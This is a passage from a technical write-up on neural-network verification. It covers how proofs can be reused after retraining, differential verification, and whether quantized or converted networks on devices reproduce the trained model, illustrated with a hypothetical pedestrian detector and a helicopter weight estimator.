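Suppose the old proof covers two inputs between 1 and 2, and engineers extend both ranges by 0.01 at each end. Every added input then lies within 0.02 of an old one. In Cheng and Yan's example ℓ is 100, so each new output lies within 2 of an old one. If the old outputs lay between 1 and 8, the new ones lie between −1 and 10. The safe set runs from −10 to 10, so the property still holds.

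This argument covers added inputs but not changed parameters. The constant applies to *f*, and retraining may make the network more sensitive. To use the argument for *f′*, engineers would need a new constant and a proof that *f′* is safe on the original inputs.

### A test on a model car

Cheng and Yan tried the layer bounds on a one-tenth-scale vehicle that follows a lane using a camera. Its network takes a 224-by-224-pixel image and outputs one number, which sets how far to the left or right the vehicle should aim. They fine-tuned the network four times in succession and measured the time for each recheck as a share of the original proof time. They also measured the time needed when the range of inputs grew but the parameters stayed the same.

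| Share of original proof time | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | 37.52% | 4.19% | 4.68% | 8.52% |
| More inputs, same parameters | 5.27% | 0.72% | 0.16% | 1.34% |

The property held every time. The saving was smallest in the first case because the original proof had been quick.

The times after fine-tuning assume that the two checks run in parallel. Cheng and Yan split the network into two parts, checked each, and reported only the slower check's time. Running the checks one after the other could take up to twice as long, or as much as 75% of the original time in the first case and 17% in the fourth.

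A more serious limitation is that the proofs leave out the convolution layers, which scan the image for local patterns. Verification tools could not handle these layers, so Cheng and Yan verified only the layers that follow. For *D* they took the range of values the convolution layers had produced on the recorded images and widened it somewhat. The proof does not guarantee that a new image will produce values within that range, so they monitored the network while the vehicle drove and enlarged the range when necessary.

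They also froze the convolution layers during fine-tuning. Otherwise, the same image could have produced different values, and the recorded range would no longer have applied. The invented manufacturer could freeze these layers in its pedestrian detector too, but then retraining could not teach the detector to pick out new visual patterns in the dark.

### Starting from the old division into cases

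*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) reuses a different part of the old proof. Its method builds on **branch and bound**, which divides a hard problem into easier cases. A verifier can describe a ReLU neuron exactly if it has determined whether the neuron's input is negative. If the input could be negative or positive, the verifier has to approximate. When the approximation is too rough to prove the property, the verifier picks a neuron and treats the two possibilities as separate cases. It keeps dividing cases until it has proved them all or found an input that violates the property.

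Ugare and colleagues' worked example has two inputs, four ReLU neurons and a requirement that the output be at least −14. On the old version, the verifier's first calculation proves only that the output is at least −21. After four divisions, the verifier has proved all five final cases, using nine calculations. For the new version, it can begin with those five cases, so it needs only five calculations if each succeeds. Ugare and colleagues also remove divisions that contributed little to the old proof, which leaves three cases and three calculations.

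The cases still cover every input however much the parameters change, and the verifier proves each one again on the new version, so a poor division can waste time but cannot lead to a false proof. Other methods reuse conflicts, which are combinations of cases that the verifier has ruled out. Reusing them takes more care, because a combination that was impossible with the old parameters may be possible with the new ones. *MUC-G4* (2025) uses conflicts from an original network to speed up verification of a compressed one, and warns that removing neurons or connections can make the old subproblems inapplicable. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) keeps the network fixed and changes only the property or the inputs.

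Ugare and colleagues tested their program, IVAN, mainly on networks whose weights they had rounded to 16 or 8 bits. On average, it was 2.4 times as fast as verifying from scratch for image classifiers, and 3.8 times as fast for the aircraft collision-avoidance networks of ACAS Xu. In the best case, it cut the time from 75.5 seconds to 1.7. The gains were larger when the weights changed less. On the five image classifiers, IVAN was between 1.9 and 4.4 times as fast with 16-bit weights, but only 1.3 to 2.0 times as fast with 8-bit weights. For one 8-bit network, reusing all the old cases without removing any took about a third longer than verifying from scratch. Retraining on new images could change the weights much more than rounding does, so the gains may be smaller for retrained networks.

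For changes to the last layer alone, Ugare and colleagues prove a limit within which the old cases are certain to be enough. Suppose the property requires a weighted sum of the outputs to be at least zero, and the old proof shows that the sum is never below some positive number, the slack. Then the old cases suffice if:

> size of the change in weights ≤ slack ÷ (size of the property's own weights × largest size of the last layer's input)

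With a slack of 3, property weights of size 1 and a largest input of size 20, the change may have a size of up to 0.15, where "size" means the square root of the sum of the squares. This limit does not cover changes to earlier layers, which fine-tuning often makes as well.

### Bounding the difference between two versions

**Differential verification** compares the old and new versions directly, to prove that their outputs differ by less than some number ε for every input in a region. Calculating a separate range of outputs for each version and comparing the ranges works badly, because it allows the two versions to have different inputs. Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020), in *ReluDiff*, give the example of *f*(*x*) = 2.1*x* and *f′*(*x*) = 2*x*, with *x* between −1 and 1. The outputs range from −2.1 to 2.1 and from −2 to 2, so the ranges alone allow a difference of up to 4.1, with *x* equal to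 1 in one function and −1 in the other. The true difference is 0.1*x*, which is never more than 0.1.

ReluDiff pairs each neuron in the old version with its counterpart in the new one and calculates a bound on the difference between them, layer by layer. If the bound on the final outputs is too wide, it divides the input region along the input that seems to have the most influence on the difference, then tries again. The two versions must have the same structure.

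As a basic test, Paulsen and colleagues compared a network with an exact copy of itself. Their tool, ReluDiff, proved in less than a second that the outputs were the same. An existing verifier, ReluVal, ran for several hours without finishing, and another, DeepPoly, could not have proved it in any amount of time. They then shortened weights from 32 to 16 bits and tried to prove 842 bounds on the resulting differences. ReluDiff proved 745, while neither of the others proved more than 413.

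Later programs calculate tighter bounds. For a difficult neuron, ReluDiff falls back on a fixed range, while *NeuroDiff* (2020) uses linear expressions that keep some of the connection with the inputs. *SimCert* (2026) attributes NeuroDiff's greater precision to these expressions. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) introduced VeryDiff, which tracks the two networks and their difference as three linked geometric shapes. VeryDiff proved 457 bounds to NeuroDiff's 410 on networks for recognising handwritten digits, and 169 to 121 on ACAS Xu networks.

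Teuber and colleagues made their new versions by removing connections and, in some cases, training further. On one set of digit networks, their tool VeryDiff proved twice as many bounds as α,β-CROWN, a leading general verifier, but found only 62 real violations, compared with 110 for α,β-CROWN. Engineers might therefore want to run both.

The advantage of differential verification depends on the versions being similar. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) reports that the method gives tighter bounds than standard verifiers when two networks have the same structure and similar weights. A network retrained from new random starting parameters cannot be expected to resemble the old one neuron by neuron, even if it gives much the same answers. A manufacturer that wants to use differential verification should therefore fine-tune the old version.

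### Why closeness needs a margin

A small difference between versions does not make the new one safe. Suppose a requirement says that a score must stay above a threshold *t*, and engineers have proved that the old version's score is at least *t* + *m* throughout a region. The extra amount *m* is the safety margin. If they also prove that the two versions differ by less than ε, then throughout that region:

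> new score > *t* + *m* − ε

The new version therefore meets the requirement whenever ε is no larger than *m*. Without a margin, the old score could be just above the threshold, and a slight drop could put the new score below it.

The made-up detector with two weights and a threshold of 0.65 shows both outcomes. Retraining lowered its weight for wheels by 0.1. If the wheels value is always between 0 and 1, no score can fall by more than 0.1, so every case that used to score above 0.75 still scores above the threshold. That covers the person on foot, who scored 0.90, but not the wheelchair user, who scored 0.68 and whom the new version misses.

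A classifier chooses the class with the highest score. If each score can shift by up to ε between versions, the winning score may fall by ε while a rival rises by ε, so the answer is sure to stay the same only if the winner was ahead by more than 2ε. Teuber and colleagues confirm that two networks can have similar scores and still classify some inputs differently.

They also found that differential verification does not help to prove that two networks always choose the same class. Such a proof has to cover inputs on which the old version's top two scores were almost equal, and for those inputs even a tight bound on the difference between the networks' scores allows the class to change. They therefore require agreement only where the old version's confidence, a number between 0 and 1 calculated from its scores with the softmax formula, is at least δ. The top score is then higher than every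 other score by at least ln(δ ÷ (1 − δ)). At 90% confidence this gap is at least 2.2, so the class cannot change if each score moves by less than about 1.1.

In a test on networks that classify sprays of particles at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, VeryDiff proved 77 cases of this weaker property and α,β-CROWN proved 18. The property does not cover inputs on which the old version had low confidence, and a night-time detector may well have low confidence when classifying wheelchair users. Where the old version was confident but wrong, the property requires the new version to give the same wrong answer.

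Manufacturers retrain to change some outputs, so requiring the new version to stay close to the old one everywhere would make little sense. They could require it only in regions where the old version was correct by a proven margin, and check the property directly elsewhere. Differences can also accumulate over several updates. If the original margin was 0.1 and each of three updates moves the score by up to 0.04, each change is within the margin by itself, but together they could lower the score by 0.12. Engineers therefore need to compare every update with the version for which they proved the margin, or prove the margin again.

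### When sharing proofs saves no time

Engineers often have many similar properties to prove about the same network. For example, a two-by-two-pixel patch can sit in 729 places on a standard image of a handwritten digit, and each position is a separate problem. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues, 2021) reduces the work with **templates**. A template is a set of values at some layer for which the verifier has already proved that the remaining layers give the correct answer. For each new problem, the verifier calculates bounds up to that layer. If the bounds lie inside the template, the proof is finished.

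Researchers compared two sets of bounds in a network with five layers of 100 neurons: bounds for randomly placed patches, and bounds from a proof about slight changes to the whole image. The patch bounds fell inside the whole-image bounds 61% of the time at the first layer and 83% at the fifth, but by the fifth layer there was almost no computation left to skip.

Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, examined this trade-off in August 2026. If every layer takes about the same time to analyse, then before the costs of making and searching templates:

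> share of work saved = share of problems that match × (layers after the template ÷ all layers)

In a seven-layer network, an 80% match rate at the third layer saves 46% of the work, while the same rate at the sixth saves only 11%. Templates are worthwhile only if they save more work than they add.

Match rates varied widely with the images and how the network had been trained. To cover many problems, a template has to allow for every neuron whose input could be either negative or positive in any of them. If these neurons differ from one problem to the next, the template becomes too broad for the verifier to prove anything about it. In the main experiments, templates matched none of the problems on ordinary networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs.

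With templates at layers chosen in advance, verification ran up to 1.91 times as fast where matches were common, but 1% to 14% slower where they were rare. Das and colleagues wrote a program, FastCert, that tries 200 sample problems for each image, then decides whether to use templates and where to put them. On average, it was 1.13 times as fast as the fixed arrangement. Where templates did not help, it slowed verification by an average of 1.6%, compared with 10.1% for the fixed arrangement.

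These experiments shared proofs between problems on one unchanged network. After an update, a template is still valid if only the layers before it have changed. Otherwise, engineers must prove it again for the new layers, but doing so might restore many results at once. Das and colleagues describe earlier work that adapted templates to rounded copies of a network. For a retrained detector, however, engineers would do well to try a sample of problems first, as FastCert does, before relying on templates to save work.

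### When the unsafe region changes

A proof can also stop holding while the network stays the same, because something that was safe has become unsafe. Lv, Wang and colleagues studied this problem in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (November 2026). In their experiments, a neural network controls a simulated system that must avoid certain regions, and new obstacles appear after release.

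The original proof uses a **barrier certificate**, a function that assigns a number to every state the system can be in. It must satisfy three conditions:

- every starting state has a value of zero or less;
- every unsafe state has a value above zero;
- from any state that is not unsafe, the next state's value is at most λ times the current one, where λ is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

A system that starts at a value of zero or less therefore never rises above zero, so it never reaches an unsafe state. A new obstacle may cover states with values of zero or less, which would break the second condition.

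Lv and colleagues draw a box around the obstacle and leave the certificate, which is a neural network, unchanged outside it. Inside the box, they keep the network's earlier layers and calculate new weights for the last one. They check the conditions on a grid of states, with a margin based on Lipschitz constants to cover the states between grid points. If no suitable weights exist, they adjust the controller too. If that fails, they retrain both the controller and the certificate for the box alone. Finally, they check that the certificates for the inside and outside fit together wherever the system can enter or leave the box.

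The repair method was tested on four small control problems, including a pendulum and a car that has to climb a hill, with five obstacles added to each, one after another. The repair succeeded every time. Retraining everything from scratch finished within its two-hour limit in only three cases, where the repair was roughly 3.5, 22 and 26 times as fast, or 17.3 times on average. The repair for the first pendulum obstacle took more than 15 minutes, far too long for a vehicle already approaching an obstacle. The method suits places such as mines, where the same machine will pass a new obstacle many times.

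After five obstacles, the controllers scored on average 16.2% lower on their tasks than the original controller. If the repair changes the controller, evidence about its other behaviour needs checking again, as it does after retraining. Without retraining, the method can recalculate only the certificate's last layer, which Lv and colleagues acknowledge may be too restrictive for more complicated systems.

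### How large a network these methods can handle

The networks in these studies have fewer than 10,000 neurons. Ugare and colleagues verified networks with 300 to 9,508 neurons, and Das and colleagues used networks with 1,400 to 8,448. When Paulsen and colleagues allowed a slight change in every pixel of a digit image, ReluDiff proved all 100 bounds on a network with 1,024 neurons, but only 22 of 100 on one with 4,096.

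The number of neurons is only a rough guide, because the training method matters too. Most of the larger networks in Ugare and colleagues' tests were specially trained to make robustness easier to prove. Their only image classifier with standard training had 512 neurons. Das and colleagues used a verifier that gives up sooner to save time. In one set of tests, it proved just over half of the properties for a CIFAR-10 network with standard training and 1,400 neurons.

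The images are also small. A handwritten digit has 784 pixels and a CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values, while the camera image in Cheng and Yan's model car has 150,528. Recent work still uses similar tests. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) bounds how far one network's output can move when its input changes slightly, and its 817 problems come from ACAS Xu, handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and traffic signs.

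A method that is fast for every network is unlikely. Teuber and colleagues proved that deciding whether two ReLU networks always choose the same class is coNP-complete, and no efficient general solution is known for such problems. Deciding whether the networks' outputs always stay within ε of each other is equally hard.

For now, a manufacturer can realistically hope to carry proofs from version to version for a small network with a few physical inputs, such as an ACAS Xu network, though it would still have to show that the proofs apply to the device running the network. For a pedestrian detector, it could try to prove properties of the last few layers, as Cheng and Yan did, but it would have to rely on tests for the earlier layers, which turn the camera image into the inputs for those last layers.

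## Checking that the network on the device reproduces the trained one

Suppose the manufacturer retrains its detector again and the new version meets both requirements on the training computers. Its engineers still need evidence that the 8-bit copy the car will run also meets them. ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024), a guide for European space projects, describes repeating the whole evaluation with the optimised network on a development computer and then testing that network on the target hardware. Alternatively, the engineers could show that the device reproduces the trained model closely enough for the earlier results to apply.

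The model on the device can be held to either of two standards. **Bit-exact replication** means that it gives exactly the same output as the trained model, to the last bit, for every input. **Preserving the requirements** is a weaker standard, which allows the outputs to differ as long as the model on the device meets every requirement that the trained model met. If a pedestrian's score changes from 0.90 to 0.89, the replication is not bit-exact, but with a threshold of 0.65 the model on the device still detects the pedestrian.

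### What each step can change

Several programs process a network between training and installation. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes most of these steps. The report comes from a project that EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean ran jointly until 2021.

| Step | What engineers or their tools do | What can change |
|---|---|---|
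| Leaving training mode | Remove whatever only training needs | Layers that behave differently during training and use |
| Export | Write the network in an exchange format, such as ONNX | Default settings and the treatment of edge cases |
| Optimisation | Merge, replace or remove operations | The order of calculations, and sometimes the function itself |
| Quantization | Replace floating-point numbers with integers | Almost every intermediate value |
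| Compilation | Choose instructions for the processor | Rounding, and the precision of intermediate values |

Export can go wrong when two programs use the same name for slightly different operations. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (Gauffriau, De Albuquerque Silva and Pagetti, 2023) gives the example of max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window of an image. If the windows do not fit the image exactly, the software adds padding around the edge. Keras adds it only on the right and at the bottom, while PyTorch adds it equally on opposite sides. Suppose a row contains the values 2, 7 and 4, and each window is two values wide. Padding on the right gives the windows (2, 7) and (4, padding), so the results are 7 and 4. Padding on both sides gives (padding, 2) and (7, 4), so the results are 2 and 7. The program does not crash, because both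 versions produce two numbers. A correct conversion has to add the padding as a separate layer.

Optimisations differ in what they change. Merging two operations, or calculating a constant in advance, does not change the network's mathematical function, and Cima and colleagues think engineers might easily prove this. Switching to a faster routine for the same operation may change the order of additions, and therefore the rounding. Pruning removes connections, which changes the mathematical function.

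For quantization, the converter needs a step size for each set of numbers. With *n* bits, the usual formula is:

> step size = (largest value − smallest value) ÷ (2ⁿ − 1)

With 8 bits and values between −1 and 1, the step is about 0.008. The converter can read the range of the parameters, but the range of the intermediate values depends on the input. Engineers therefore often estimate it by first running a sample of images through the network, a process called calibration. If one calibration image produces a value of 10 and they widen the range to between −10 and 10, the step becomes ten times as large for every image. If they keep the narrow range, the device reduces the 10 to 1.

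The method used to set the ranges can greatly affect accuracy. *Is INT8 Portable?* (Shin, 2026), a study from the Korea Automotive Technology Institute, compared two tools that converted the image-processing part of an object detector to 8 bits and left most of the rest in floating point. One tool set each range by the most extreme value in 100 images, and detection accuracy fell by 36.9%. The other used a running average, and accuracy stayed the same even though this tool converted slightly more of the network. The two tests used different sets of images, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

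Engineers can also simulate the rounding during training. The network then adapts to it, and tests of the trained model already include most of the accuracy lost to rounding.

### Conversion faults

Converters also contain bugs. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (Rane, 2026) cites a 2024 survey by Jajal and colleagues of failures in ONNX converters. In a third of those failures, the converter produced a network that computed the wrong thing. Rane also found five defects while following the documented instructions for several converters. Three stopped the conversion with an error. With the other two, the export appeared to succeed, but the device software then failed to load the network.

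Engineers often have to repair a network by hand to get it through a converter, and each repair adds a difference between the network they tested and the one in the product. In *From PyTorch to the NPU* (2026), an AI agent did this repair work for several accelerators, the specialised processors that run neural networks. A 16-bit conversion had given two outputs the same name, so the agent renamed them and then had to put the operations back into a valid order. One operation that a Qualcomm accelerator did not support split a detection network into six parts.

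The most dangerous faults produce no error message. Shin gave a Qualcomm accelerator an image classifier already in 8-bit form. The network compiled and ran normally, but the accelerator did not use the step sizes in the file, and accuracy fell from 75% to 0.5%. Qualcomm's quantization tool restored it to 73.5%. The same kind of file failed to compile for a DEEPX accelerator, which is inconvenient but much safer because the failure is visible.

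A single labelled test on the device would expose a collapse from 75% to 0.5%, but smaller faults are harder to notice. Wen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, searched for such faults by assembling 100,000 artificial networks from parts of about 4,000 real ones and running them on five accelerators with the same random inputs. Outputs counted as equal if they differed by no more than a small tolerance. Agreement with the Nvidia accelerator was 99.8% for AMD, 99.6% for Intel, 95% for Huawei and 86% for an Apple Mac. On the Huawei and Apple machines, compiling the networks also changed the results of about 1.1% of them. These were data-centre and desktop machines, and artificial networks with random inputs strain the software more than an ordinary product would, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often results would differ in a car. The causes included faulty operations and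 different treatment of exceptional values, such as the result of dividing by zero, and could well occur in a car too.

### Different answers when nothing is broken

A device model can disagree with the trained model even if every tool works as documented. Rane converted five public networks with four tools and compared each network's top answer before and after, using 7,854 images for the four image classifiers and 1,938 sentences for a text classifier. All 34 strict 32-bit conversions gave the original answer every time. The 8-bit conversions did not:

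| Image classifier and converter | Answers that changed | Change in accuracy (points) | Disagreement between two calibrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ONNX Runtime | 4.07% | −0.15 | 3.44% |
| ResNet-50, ExecuTorch | 2.48% | −0.48 | 1.73% |
| ResNet-50, LiteRT | 2.42% | −0.42 | 1.60% |
| DeiT tiny, LiteRT | 3.65% | −0.06 | 4.16% |
| EfficientNet B0, ExecuTorch | 16.97% | −9.33 | 12.55% |
| EfficientNet B0, TensorRT | 98.13% | −84.25 | 93.54% |

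An accuracy test would catch the EfficientNet conversions, but the other four would probably pass, for the same reason that the overall miss rate hid the wheelchair regressions after retraining. In the first row, the conversion corrected 102 of the original network's errors and introduced 114 new ones, a net increase of 12. About a hundred other images changed from one wrong answer to another, which does not affect accuracy.

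The new errors amount to 1.5% of the images. If the manufacturer's conversion caused new errors on the same share of its 500 wheelchair cases, it would add about seven misses. A trained model that missed 15 would then miss about 22 on the device, over the limit of 20, unless the conversion also corrected a few of the original misses.

The last column of the table compares two conversions that differ only in their 256 calibration images. The two conversions disagreed with each other about as often as either disagreed with the original. The manufacturer should therefore keep its calibration images with its other training records and treat a new set as a change to the device model. Rane ran ExecuTorch and LiteRT on a desktop processor, so the disagreement rates may differ on phone or car hardware.

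Moving an 8-bit network to another processor can change its predictions again. Shin compared the top predictions of one 8-bit copy of ResNet-50 for 1,000 images on different hardware, with all step sizes fixed.

| Processors | Same integer routine? | Agreement in 32-bit | Agreement in 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Jetson CPU and Raspberry Pi 5 | Yes | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| i.MX8M Nano and Raspberry Pi 5 | No | 1,000 | 965 |
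| i.MX8M Nano and Intel Core i9 | No | 1,000 | 961 |
| Raspberry Pi 5 and Intel Core i9 | No | 1,000 | 958 |
| Jetson graphics processor and Jetson CPU | No | 1,000 | 961 |

The 8-bit results can differ even though integer additions, unlike floating-point ones, are exact, because the device then has to multiply each total by a scaling factor and convert the result back to 8 bits. If the total is 1,270 and the factor is 0.01, one routine may round 12.7 up to 13 while another cuts it down to 12. *MLVC* (2026), a paper on video compression, describes the same problem on Apple, Intel and Qualcomm devices, where 8-bit arithmetic was supposed to remove the differences. Shin tried making every step size a power of two, which had worked for two routines on one graphics processor. Between the Raspberry Pi and the Intel processor, however, this reduced agreement from 958 to 919 or 869, depending on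 the rounding.

*Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment* (2026) compares a Mac with an RB3, a small embedded board, running the same language-model files. For each model, the researchers repeated 20 of the questions on which the two machines disagreed, three times on each machine, and all 20 disagreements came back every time. The disagreements therefore do not look like random faults, although the researchers had only one unit of each device. Each machine gave consistent answers, so repeating a test on the training computer would never have revealed the difference.

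This matters for cars that run the same network on two different computers and compare the outputs to detect a fault. If their detectors behaved like Shin's classifier, two fault-free computers would disagree on about 4% of images.

Using 32-bit numbers avoids most of these changes, but engineers have to check that the device uses them. By default, Nvidia's TensorRT may do "32-bit" calculations in a less precise format, and Rane found that this setting changed nine of MobileNetV3's 7,854 answers. Even in the strict 32-bit conversions, scores moved by up to 0.0045, which happened to be too little to change any top answer.

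### A description between training and code

The draft aviation standard ED-324 uses a **model description** to define exactly what the device should reproduce. The description records the network's operations, the connections between them and the trained parameters, and leaves out anything needed only for training. One group of engineers trains and tests the network and writes the description, and another group turns the description into software for the aircraft.

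The description can leave more or less to the second group. Valot and colleagues define four levels of detail, each of which includes the ones before it:

| Level | What the description fixes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The mathematics | Multiply the inputs by the weights and add the results |
| 1 | The number format | Use 8-bit integers, and say what happens at 127 + 1 |
| 2 | The order of operations | Add the first two products, then the third |
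| 3 | The execution on the hardware | Keep the running total in a register, and round to the nearest value |

A device that matches the training software at level 3 produces exactly the same outputs, bit for bit. Cima and colleagues call this the ideal but see practical obstacles. Engineers would have to know exactly what the training software computes, and TensorFlow alone had more than 9,500 C++ files in April 2021. They would also have to reproduce the software's order of operations on a processor that may work quite differently. Valot and colleagues add that reproducing a training program this way is very expensive and works for only one version of it.

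The lower levels constrain the device less, so its outputs may differ more from those of the trained model. The engineers then need to know how large the difference can be before the network violates its requirements.

ONNX is a popular format for model descriptions because most training programs can export it. Valot and colleagues place it at roughly level 0. Its definitions of some operations lack important details, and it records number formats but does not define what should happen when a result is out of range. Gauffriau and colleagues prefer a rival format, NNEF, which lists every setting in readable text and has a more formal specification.

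### Deriving the replication margin

Suppose a requirement limits the largest error. Let *y* be the correct value for an input *x*, *f*(*x*) the trained model's output and *g*(*x*) the device's. The device's error cannot be greater than the trained model's error plus the difference between the two outputs:

> |*g*(*x*) − *y*| ≤ |*f*(*x*) − *y*| + |*g*(*x*) − *f*(*x*)|

If *R* is the largest permitted error and *E* is the trained model's largest error on the test set, the device meets the requirement on every test case as long as:

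> |*g*(*x*) − *f*(*x*)| ≤ *R* − *E*

The right-hand side, *R* − *E*, is the replication margin.

A limit on the average error works in the same way, because the average cannot rise by more than the largest difference. Other measures need their own formulas. One of them is R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions explain, where 1 is a perfect score. If ε is the largest difference between the two models, and the bias is the trained model's average error with the signs kept, the condition that Valot and colleagues use is:

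> ε² + 2 × ε × |bias| ≤ (trained model's R² − minimum R²) × variance of the true values

The engineers calculate a margin for each requirement and use the smallest.

### The helicopter weight estimator

Valot and colleagues applied this to a network that estimates a helicopter's weight from flight data. On 4,288 test samples, its largest error was 0.55 in the network's output units against a limit of 1.0, leaving a margin of roughly 0.45. The average error was 0.053 against a limit of 0.07, leaving 0.017. R² had the tightest margin, with a value of 0.841 against a minimum of 0.83 and an allowed difference of only 0.008.

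| Number format | Where it ran | Largest difference from the trained model | Within 0.008? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | Embedded processor | 0.0000007 | Yes |
| 16-bit integer | Server | 0.0004 | Yes |
| 14-bit integer | Server | 0.002 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point | Server | 0.003 | Yes |
| 12-bit integer | Server | 0.02 | No |
| 10-bit integer | Server | 0.03 | No |

Only the 32-bit version ran on the embedded processor, an NXP T1042. The other rows show the effect of the number format, but an embedded processor could add further rounding differences. The effect also varies between networks. In a second network, which estimates the loads on an aircraft, 16-bit integers caused a difference of up to 0.002, about five times as much as in the first.

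Retraining changes the margin, even if the device and its software stay the same. The following is a **calculation from the paper's formula**, not an experiment. Suppose a retrained estimator has an R² of 0.832, still above the minimum, and its bias of −0.017 and the variance of the true values are unchanged. The published figures imply a variance of about 0.031, so the condition becomes:

> ε² + 2 × ε × 0.017 ≤ (0.832 − 0.83) × 0.031 = 0.000062

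The largest ε that satisfies this is about 0.0017. The new version meets its requirement on the training computers, but the difference of 0.003 from 16-bit floating point is now too large, even though that arithmetic is no less precise than before. The 14-bit version is so close to the limit that rounded figures can't show whether it passes. The 32-bit version still passes easily. A manufacturer that approved 16-bit arithmetic once and never recalculated the margin could install a network that fails its requirement.

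The formula for R² also gives too large a margin, because it uses the bias, in which positive and negative errors cancel. Suppose a trained model is 0.1 too high on one sample and 0.1 too low on another, so its bias is zero. If the device adds 0.01 to the first output and subtracts 0.01 from the second, the average squared error rises from 0.01 to 0.0121, but the formula allows for a rise of only 0.0001. A strict limit would use the average size of the errors, 0.053, instead of the bias. The original margin would then be about 0.003 instead of 0.008, which would put 16-bit floating point right at the limit. Rounding differences may rarely line up with a network's errors in this way, but the formula doesn't rule it out.

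### A margin for the pedestrian detector

A classifier has no simple formula of this kind. Valot and colleagues suggest trying several values of ε and calculating, for each, the worst accuracy possible if every score moved by up to ε. For a detector with a single threshold, engineers can read this accuracy off a sorted list.

Suppose the manufacturer's latest trained model misses 17 of the 500 wheelchair cases, so the device may miss up to three more. The engineers rank the wheelchair users the model finds by how far their scores exceed the threshold, starting with the smallest gap. The first four gaps are 0.004, 0.007, 0.009 and 0.015. If no score falls by 0.015 or more on the device, it can miss at most the first three of these users, and it still passes. If the next retrained model misses exactly 20 cases, the device cannot miss any more. With the same gaps, no score could then fall by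 0.004 or more.

Detectors also draw a box around each object, and a requirement may count only boxes that overlap the true one by enough. The usual measure of overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the true box is 10 by 10 pixels, and the trained model's box has the same top-left corner but is 8 by 8. The overlap is 64%. If the box on the device is one pixel smaller in each direction, the overlap falls to 49%. Under the common limit of 50%, the device has missed an object that the trained model detected.

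### Exact replication on board

In *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (August 2026), Valot, Mechouche and colleagues took the stricter route of requiring the device to reproduce the trained model bit for bit. Helicopters have no sensor for their own weight in flight, and crews rely on a cautious sum of the weights of the aircraft, fuel, passengers and cargo. The new estimator uses 14 flight measurements over 25 time steps during take-off.

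The team checked nine combinations of processor, compiler and number format on the test set, and eight passed. The ninth failed because of an instruction called fused multiply-add, which multiplies two numbers and adds a third but rounds only once, at the end. With three significant digits, 1.23 × 4.56 = 5.6088 rounds to 5.61, and subtracting 5.60 leaves 0.01. The fused instruction subtracts 5.60 before rounding and gives 0.0088. When the team switched this instruction off in the compiler, the same processor reproduced the trained model exactly.

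Four of the combinations used 16-bit integers. Their outputs would almost certainly not match those of a 32-bit floating-point network bit for bit, so the comparison was presumably with a 16-bit version on the training computer. In that case, someone still has to show that the 16-bit version meets the requirements.

Exact replication has a clear advantage after retraining, because a network that meets its requirement in training, by however small a margin, also meets it on the device. An estimator that passed with an R² of 0.8301 would still pass. To make retraining easier, the team stores the parameters in a separate file with a checksum, so engineers can install new ones without changing the code. To make sure that new parameters cannot push intermediate results out of range, they replaced some of the network's functions with simpler ones whose outputs always stay between 0 and 1. They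 also require one measure of the weights' total size to stay below its value before training. They expect training to keep the weights within this limit because weights usually stay close to their starting values, but they check every new set because this isn't guaranteed.

This approach suits a network small enough to run in 32-bit or 16-bit arithmetic. The car manufacturer could use part of it by treating the 8-bit version on the training computers as the trained model and running all its accuracy tests on that version. The car would then only have to reproduce 8-bit results. Shin's comparison suggests that this works when the training computers and the car's computer use the same integer routine.

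Better descriptions would make exact replication easier. A working group called SONNX is defining a safety-related profile of ONNX that specifies each operation precisely. Valot is an author of the group's 2026 paper. The August study describes the profile as promising but lists three drawbacks: few people in machine learning use the format, its strict definitions rule out optimisations that make a network fast on particular hardware, and it would need approved import and export tools. For the weight estimator, the team exported the network in ordinary ONNX, redesigned the algorithm in an established aviation tool and compared the two by inspection.

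### How far agreement on a test set can be trusted

Both helicopter studies compared the device's outputs with the trained model's on test samples. Other inputs may produce larger differences. If the difference stays within the margin on all of 4,288 randomly chosen inputs, it could still exceed the margin on as many as 0.07% of inputs, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a camera that takes 30 images a second would produce one such image every 48 seconds on average.

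EASA's guidance limits this check to the test set, which Valot and colleagues (2025) say may be neither sufficient nor appropriate. Engineers choose a test set to represent normal operation, but rounding differences may be greatest on unusual inputs. For example, headlights shining straight into the camera could produce intermediate values beyond the calibration range, which 8-bit arithmetic would cut off. If the test set has no such image, the comparison will not reveal the error.

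Engineers can improve the check by choosing inputs on which a small difference could change the answer. Before converting anything, Rane picked the 200 training images for which the original network's top two answers were closest. Every one of the 40 image conversions that altered 0.5% or more of the answers on the full test also changed at least one answer on these images. The exact conversions changed none. One 8-bit conversion of ResNet-50 changed 51 of the 200 answers, compared with 10 on 200 random images. The manufacturer could make a similar set from pedestrians whose scores are just above the threshold, including plenty of wheelchair users. Such a set is good at showing that a conversion has changed some answers, but the engineers need the full test to find out whether a requirement still holds.

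The manufacturer can also run large amounts of unlabelled night footage through both models after each retraining. This makes engineers more likely to find rare large differences, and they can add the footage that produces them to the permanent test set. But the largest difference observed is only a lower limit on the true maximum. Valot and colleagues leave a proof of that maximum to future research.

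## Why a proof about the trained network may not cover the device

Unlike a comparison on test images, a proof covers every input in a region. Engineers who have proved a requirement for the trained network might therefore argue as follows:

1. A sound verifier has proved that the network, calculated with exact real numbers, meets the requirement for every input in *D*.
2. The device computes the same function as this real-number network.
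3. Therefore the device meets the requirement for every input in *D*.

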